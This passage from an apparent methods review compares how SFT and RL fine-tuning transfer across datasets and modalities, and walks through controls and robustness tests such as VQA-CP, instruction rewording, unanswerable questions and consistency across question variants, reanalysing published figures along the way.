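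X-Reasoner's gains on medical questions don't directly contradict this study, because its base model was larger and its most successful version was first trained to imitate 114,000 worked solutions from a stronger model.

TabFact scores also give some indirect evidence about transfer from text to tables. In the controlled experiment, the base model scored 66.8%. It scored 67.8% after training on mathematics, 66.4% after training on code and 65.8% after training on knowledge, so there was little sign of transfer in any of the three cases. Five of the published models shared a base model and had been trained on mathematics, code or both. Their TabFact scores changed by between −4.2 and +4.6 points.

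This evidence has limits beyond the small number of training runs. TabFact requires only a verdict, so a model can do fairly well without returning any value from the table. Hu and colleagues also did not train on a text benchmark that differed from TabFact only in modality. A better test would be to train a model on questions about Wikipedia passages, then have it find and combine values in Wikipedia tables.

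### Does reinforcement learning carry over better than imitation?

X-Reasoner transferred about equally well after SFT and after RL, at 40.4% and 40.6% on MMMU-Pro. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* reports a much larger difference between the two. Its card game asks a model to combine four card values into 24, and its navigation task asks it to follow directions through a city. Each has a text version and an image version. The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which first had a round of SFT to teach it the answer format. These are its scores under changed conditions, in per cent:

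| Task | Change at test time | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Different values for jack, queen and king | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | Different values for jack, queen and king | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text | "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images | "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
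| Cards as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images | Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL helped in all six cases and SFT hurt in all six. When the navigation rules changed, SFT lowered the score from 80.8% to 1.3%, which suggests that the model kept giving compass directions when the new rules required "left" or "right". The results for other cities are less precise than they look. All three percentages are multiples of one-eighteenth, which is consistent with a test of only 18 routes. If the test was that small, the apparent harm from SFT is one route.

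The advantage of RL also depended on the set-up. The model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and with equal computing, RL's gain on the changed card rules grew from 0.5 points with one check to 6.0 with ten. RL failed completely without initial SFT, because the base model's rambling answers received no useful rewards. It also failed to restore performance under new rules when it started from a model with too much SFT. In the image version of the card game, RL improved the model's reading of the cards, while SFT made it worse. But these experiments didn't test whether either method could transfer a skill from text to images, since each model was trained and tested in the same modality.

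### Hard examples as an explanation

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that the difference between the two methods comes partly from the examples they learn from. In GRPO, a common form of RL, the model answers each question several times. Each answer then receives a weight

A = (r − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + δ),

where r is the answer's reward, the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to the same question, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns almost nothing from that question. RL therefore skips questions that are too easy or too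 hard for the model, whereas SFT trains on all of them.

Lu and colleagues sorted training examples into easy, medium and hard, according to whether a model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) separately on equal numbers of each kind. When a seven-billion-parameter model was trained to name objects in photographs, hard examples raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Medium examples raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points. The effect was much weaker in a second task, locating an object from a description.

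They next compared full training runs. The figures are averages over four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short initial stage | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| SFT on all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| RL on all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1.)

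SFT without the hard examples did better on average than RL. RL appeared to generalise better than ordinary SFT mostly because ordinary SFT made the model worse. Compared with the starting model, RL gained only about half a point, while ordinary SFT lost between 1 and 1.5 points. On the artistic pictures, even RL lowered the larger model's score, from 57.3% to 51.4%.

Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the photograph data, but they produced larger changes to the model's weights. Some may have had doubtful labels, which would also explain why imitating them did harm. RL still beat SFT on filtered data on the artistic pictures, by 50.6% to 45.0%, when Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller model. They didn't repeat the card game or the navigation task, so their explanation for that earlier result is plausible but untested, as is the possibility that both hard examples and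 unvaried instructions contributed. For a transfer test, it therefore makes sense to filter the SFT data by difficulty, or at least report its difficulty, before attributing a difference to the training method.

### From images back to text

Training on images can also transfer to text tasks. In *MATRIX*, McGrath, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-7B on materials science, using text problems, laboratory images with written explanations, or both. The images included electron-microscope pictures and X-ray diffraction patterns. Five test tasks required interpreting such images, and three used only text. A language model graded the long answers from 0 to 1.

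The team also broke the link between images and explanations in three further versions of the joint training. They swapped the images between examples, removed them, or swapped the explanations. These are the average grades, multiplied by 100:

| Training | Five image tasks | Three text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Text only | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Images with explanations | 59.4 | 56.3 |
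| Both | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| Both, with images swapped | 29.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, with images removed | 26.3 | 55.6 |
| Both, with explanations swapped | 0.5 | 52.7 |

Training on text alone raised the image score by about 3 points. Training on images raised the text score by about 8 points, more than training on text did. McGrath and colleagues conclude that connecting images correctly with explanations improves how the model represents scientific concepts, which then helps it answer text questions.

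The controls support only part of this conclusion. Joint training raised the text score by 12 points, and 7 to 9 of those remained when the images were wrong or missing. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the text of the problems and explanations. Correct images added 3 to 5 points, but that difference is uncertain. Most of the task scores are multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with about 50 questions per task, each graded in steps of 0.25.

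A model can thus learn a good deal from the text in an "image" training set. To measure what the images contribute, researchers need to repeat the training with the same text but no images. McGrath and colleagues ran that control only for the joint training, so it remains unclear how much of the 8-point gain from training on the image data alone depended on the images.

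## What a result shows about robustness

A held-out score alone does not show whether training taught a skill that carries over to other datasets. A model trained on HotpotQA that scores 70% on a table dataset may have scored as high before that training. If it scores 30%, it may have found most of the answers but written them in a form the scoring program rejected.

### Other explanations for a good score

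| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The base model already had the skill | Give the base model the same test and report the gain |
| Almost any further training would have helped | Train a copy of the base model on unrelated data |
| The pretraining data contained the test questions | Add a dataset that is newer than the base model |
| The source and held-out datasets share a shortcut | Withhold the evidence before and after training, and test on data where the shortcut fails |
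| The held-out dataset is easy, or very like the source | Compare with a model trained on the held-out dataset's own data, and add a less similar dataset |
| The gain is luck | Pair the answers and repeat the training |

Shared shortcuts are the hardest to exclude, because a researcher can test only for patterns that somebody has thought of. A control can also change more than it is meant to. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) tested whether models recall the answers to multiple-choice questions or work them out. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so a model had to reject every remaining option. On the English version of MMLU, GPT-4o's score fell from 84% to 58% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 66% to 9%.

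These models are old now, but the result is still a useful warning. Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat such drops as evidence of memorisation. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The team suggests this is because "none of the others" is seldom the right answer in real exams. Across all the models, the average relative fall in accuracy was 57% on MMLU and 50% on unpublished exam questions, so leaked questions probably explain only a small part of the drop.

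### Other explanations for a bad score

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The answers are right but in the wrong form | Score them leniently and have people grade a sample |
| The model can't read the input | Supply a correct text version |
| The model lacks a fact that the question takes for granted | Supply the fact |
| The question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong | Have people answer a sample without seeing the references |
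| The dataset is harder than the source benchmark | Compare with a model trained on the dataset's own data |

A small share of wrong reference answers can account for a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose that 5% of a dataset's reference answers are wrong and that a model correctly answers 90% of the remaining questions. Its real errors on those questions make up 9.5% of the dataset. If the scoring program also marks it wrong on the faulty 5%, about a third of its apparent errors are due to faults in the dataset.

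The share is even higher when researchers collect questions because models fail on them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from easy questions that at least one leading model had answered incorrectly. At least three of four people had solved the main question in each of 251 groups of related questions. A closer audit removed 115 of these groups because of ambiguity, wrong references, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

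### Why a few datasets can't stand for future uses

A confidence interval for a held-out score applies only to other questions that the same people could have written in the same way, not to a hospital's records or the way next year's users will phrase their questions. To extend the result to future uses, researchers would have to list those uses and draw some at random. In practice, they choose datasets that are public, well known and easy to score.

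Even a random sample of uses would prove little if it were small. If training helped in all six uses sampled, it could still fail to help in up to 39% of all uses at the 95% confidence level, because the chance of six successes at that failure rate is 0.61⁶, or about 0.05.

Published datasets also overlap in what they measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no better than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Benchmarks with the same answer format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability. Success on five multiple-choice datasets is therefore weaker evidence than five independent successes would be. Which method looks best can also depend on the choice of datasets, a problem that *The Role of Rigor in Artificial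 Intelligence* (2026) discusses as the "benchmark lottery".

Most datasets include each question in only one wording, with evidence that is complete and true. High scores on them do not show how well a model performs when the wording changes, when evidence is missing or misleading, or when someone is trying to make it fail. Measuring this requires tests that deliberately change one of these conditions.

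### VQA-CP: changing how often each answer is right

VQA-CP is the best-known test of this kind for questions about photographs. In their 2017 paper, Agrawal and colleagues grouped VQA's questions by their opening words and their answer, so that all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In the first version, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most common in the test. The team chose the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training, and deliberately kept the kind of photograph the same.

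A program that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scored 32.1% on the ordinary VQAv2 split and 8.8% on VQA-CP, a version in which answer frequencies differ sharply between training and test. In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues tested eight versions of ViLBERT and ALBEF, whose accuracy was 21.8 to 25.6 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQAv2. The smallest drop was from 71.0% to 49.2%. The team concluded that the models still relied on answer frequencies and made too little use of the pictures. These models are now outdated, and the test is close to a worst case, since answer frequencies would rarely change so completely in real use.

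Teney and colleagues object in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a method can exploit knowledge of how the split was made by avoiding the answers that were common in training. The table gives their results, in per cent, for three systems trained on VQA-CP. The first column of scores comes from 8,000 questions they held back from the training set.

| System | Held-back training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, numbers | Test, other |
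|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Random answers, favouring those rare in training | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Network with a penalty, tuned on the test | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

The best published scores of the time, 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on numbers, were both below the random program's. The penalty in the last row discourages the network from giving the right answer when it receives the wrong picture. It raised the test score by 16.6 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess, rose by only 0.2 points and accuracy on questions held back from the training set fell by 10.5. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on the "other" questions and testing the same trained model on the held-back questions.

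A method cannot score well on a dataset that somebody else collected just by inverting a simple rule. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that such a test is closer to what a deployed system will face, because users change many things at once. But a low score can have many causes, including differences in answer form and difficulty. With VQA-CP, the photographs, question writers and scoring rule stay the same, so the changed answer frequencies are the most likely cause of a drop. The two kinds of test work best together, because the other dataset shows whether performance falls and the controlled change helps to explain why.

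### Gains that disappear when the instruction changes

Average accuracy can change little even when rewording the questions changes many individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks and turned off random sampling, so that only the wording varied. On GSM8K, the answer that GPT-3.5 gave most often across the wordings of a question was right 1.5 percentage points more often than its answer to the original wording. Yet the two answers differed on 12.7% of the questions, with improvements on some offsetting losses on others.

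*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8 to 23% of the answers. Removing the slide or substituting the wrong one made no detectable difference to the accuracy of SlideChat, the most stable of the four. Stability is therefore not enough to show robustness, because a system that ignores the evidence will also be stable when the evidence changes.

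A transfer test should above all check whether the gain from training survives a change in the instruction's wording. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models by RL on exam, medical and document questions with images. They tested the base and trained models with the instruction used in training, then with up to 15 rewordings of it, keeping the image and question the same. They compared standard RL with their own method, PIRL, which varies the instruction during training and rewards a wrong answer in the right format more than a response from which it can't extract an answer.

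The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains over its base model when both receive the same instructions. The researchers count the three marked datasets as out-of-distribution.

| Dataset | Standard RL, usual instruction | Standard RL, reworded | PIRL, usual instruction | PIRL, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (school mathematics and science) | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| MathVista | 1.7 | −3.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
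| Olympiad physics (OOD) | −1.0 | −1.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 8.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 5.1 | −1.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medicine, OOD) | −2.7 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| DocVQA (OOD) | 2.3 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.3 | −0.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

With standard RL, the average gain disappeared when the instruction changed, and only VQA-RAD kept a clear gain. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain fell from 2.1 points to 0.5. Part of the loss may come from answer format, because the instruction also specifies how to mark the final answer, and a model scores zero if it keeps marking answers the old way.

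A second test in the same paper shows why the base model must also be evaluated on the altered questions. The test converted MathVista's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and the trained models' scores fell by 47 to 49 points. The base models' scores also fell by 47 points, so we can infer almost nothing about the training from the drop.

### Getting every version right

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency in much stronger models. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

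C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying this over the four questions gives the group's score, the chance that all 16 answers are right. The measure is strict. One wrong answer among a group's 24 lowers its score to 5/15, or a third.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their group scores averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on group scores. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 behind on group scores.

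Most of the drop in the top five models' scores came from the variants. On average, these models got 96.9% of single answers right, and the chance of four right answers to the same question was 95.5%. If a model fails 4.5% of questions independently, it will get all four in a group right 0.955⁴ of the time, or 83%, which is close to the actual result. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. A correct answer to one version is therefore a poor guarantee that the model will get the other versions right. The variants were about as hard as the originals, so this doesn't mean that rewording itself confuses the models.

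The nine best models had group scores of 83 to 97% on text and 64 to 89% on questions with images. These scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because a question was included only if at least one earlier model got it wrong. The models also can't be fully compared with people, because a single person answered 90.8% of the main questions correctly but nobody measured how consistently people answer all four versions.

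### Missing evidence, misleading evidence and attack

A model that always answers can do well on a dataset in which every question has an answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made questions from MMMU unanswerable by masking or cropping the picture, adding contradictions or removing a necessary condition. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 declined to answer 4.9% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. When the prompt stressed the consequences of a wrong answer, they declined 37.2% and 41.7%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 6.5 points for GPT-5 and 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are at least a year old, but the comparison shows that how often a model declines depends heavily on the prompt.

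Madhusudhan and colleagues report that models tended to decline to answer when evidence was absent, but tried to reconcile evidence that was damaged or contradictory. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), however, three models never refused a question when the images were missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Because edits to an image can reveal that a question is unanswerable, the dataset in *From Knowing to Abstaining* uses unedited photographs that don't show what the question asks about.

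A deliberate attack differs from all of these tests because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose a model fails on a random 2% of the possible wordings of a request. An ordinary user will rarely notice, but an attacker who can try 100 wordings has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding one that works. Average accuracy can't rule this out. PIRL's training searches for changes that make the model fail, but it alters the numbers that represent the instruction inside the model, and the altered numbers may not match any text a person could type. Evidence about attacks has to come from people or programs that search for failures in the finished system.

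### Questions to ask about a claim

Tang and colleagues claim in their title to improve "generalization robustness". These questions apply to any such claim, and the answers here are for PIRL.

| Question | Answer for PIRL |
|---|---|
| What changed between training and testing? | The dataset, and sometimes the topic within a subject. All the tests use images, as the training did, so there is no new modality. |
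| How much did the model gain over its base model on held-out data? | With the usual instruction, 1.1, 0.0 and 2.7 points for the older model, and 2.1, 0.3 and 2.8 for the newer one. |
| Could the gains be luck? | The scores are averages of three runs. The researchers treat differences within about 1.5 points as inconclusive when they compare wordings. By that standard, three of the six gains are clear. |
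| Which other explanations do the controls exclude? | The base-model scores exclude existing skill. The main results include no run without images and no test for leaks, and both base models are Qwen models. |
| Could the method exploit the way the test was made? | Training used five instruction templates and the test used up to 15, so the result is strongest for templates that training left out. |
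| Does the test cover the kind of robustness claimed? | It covers reworded instructions, but it reports average accuracy and not whether the same questions stay right. |

The results support the claim that PIRL keeps more of its gains than standard RL when the instruction changes. The evidence for transfer to new datasets is weaker, because the only clear gains are on DocVQA for both models and on olympiad physics for the newer one. On GMAI-MMBench with reworded instructions, the newer model scored 2.6 points below its base model.
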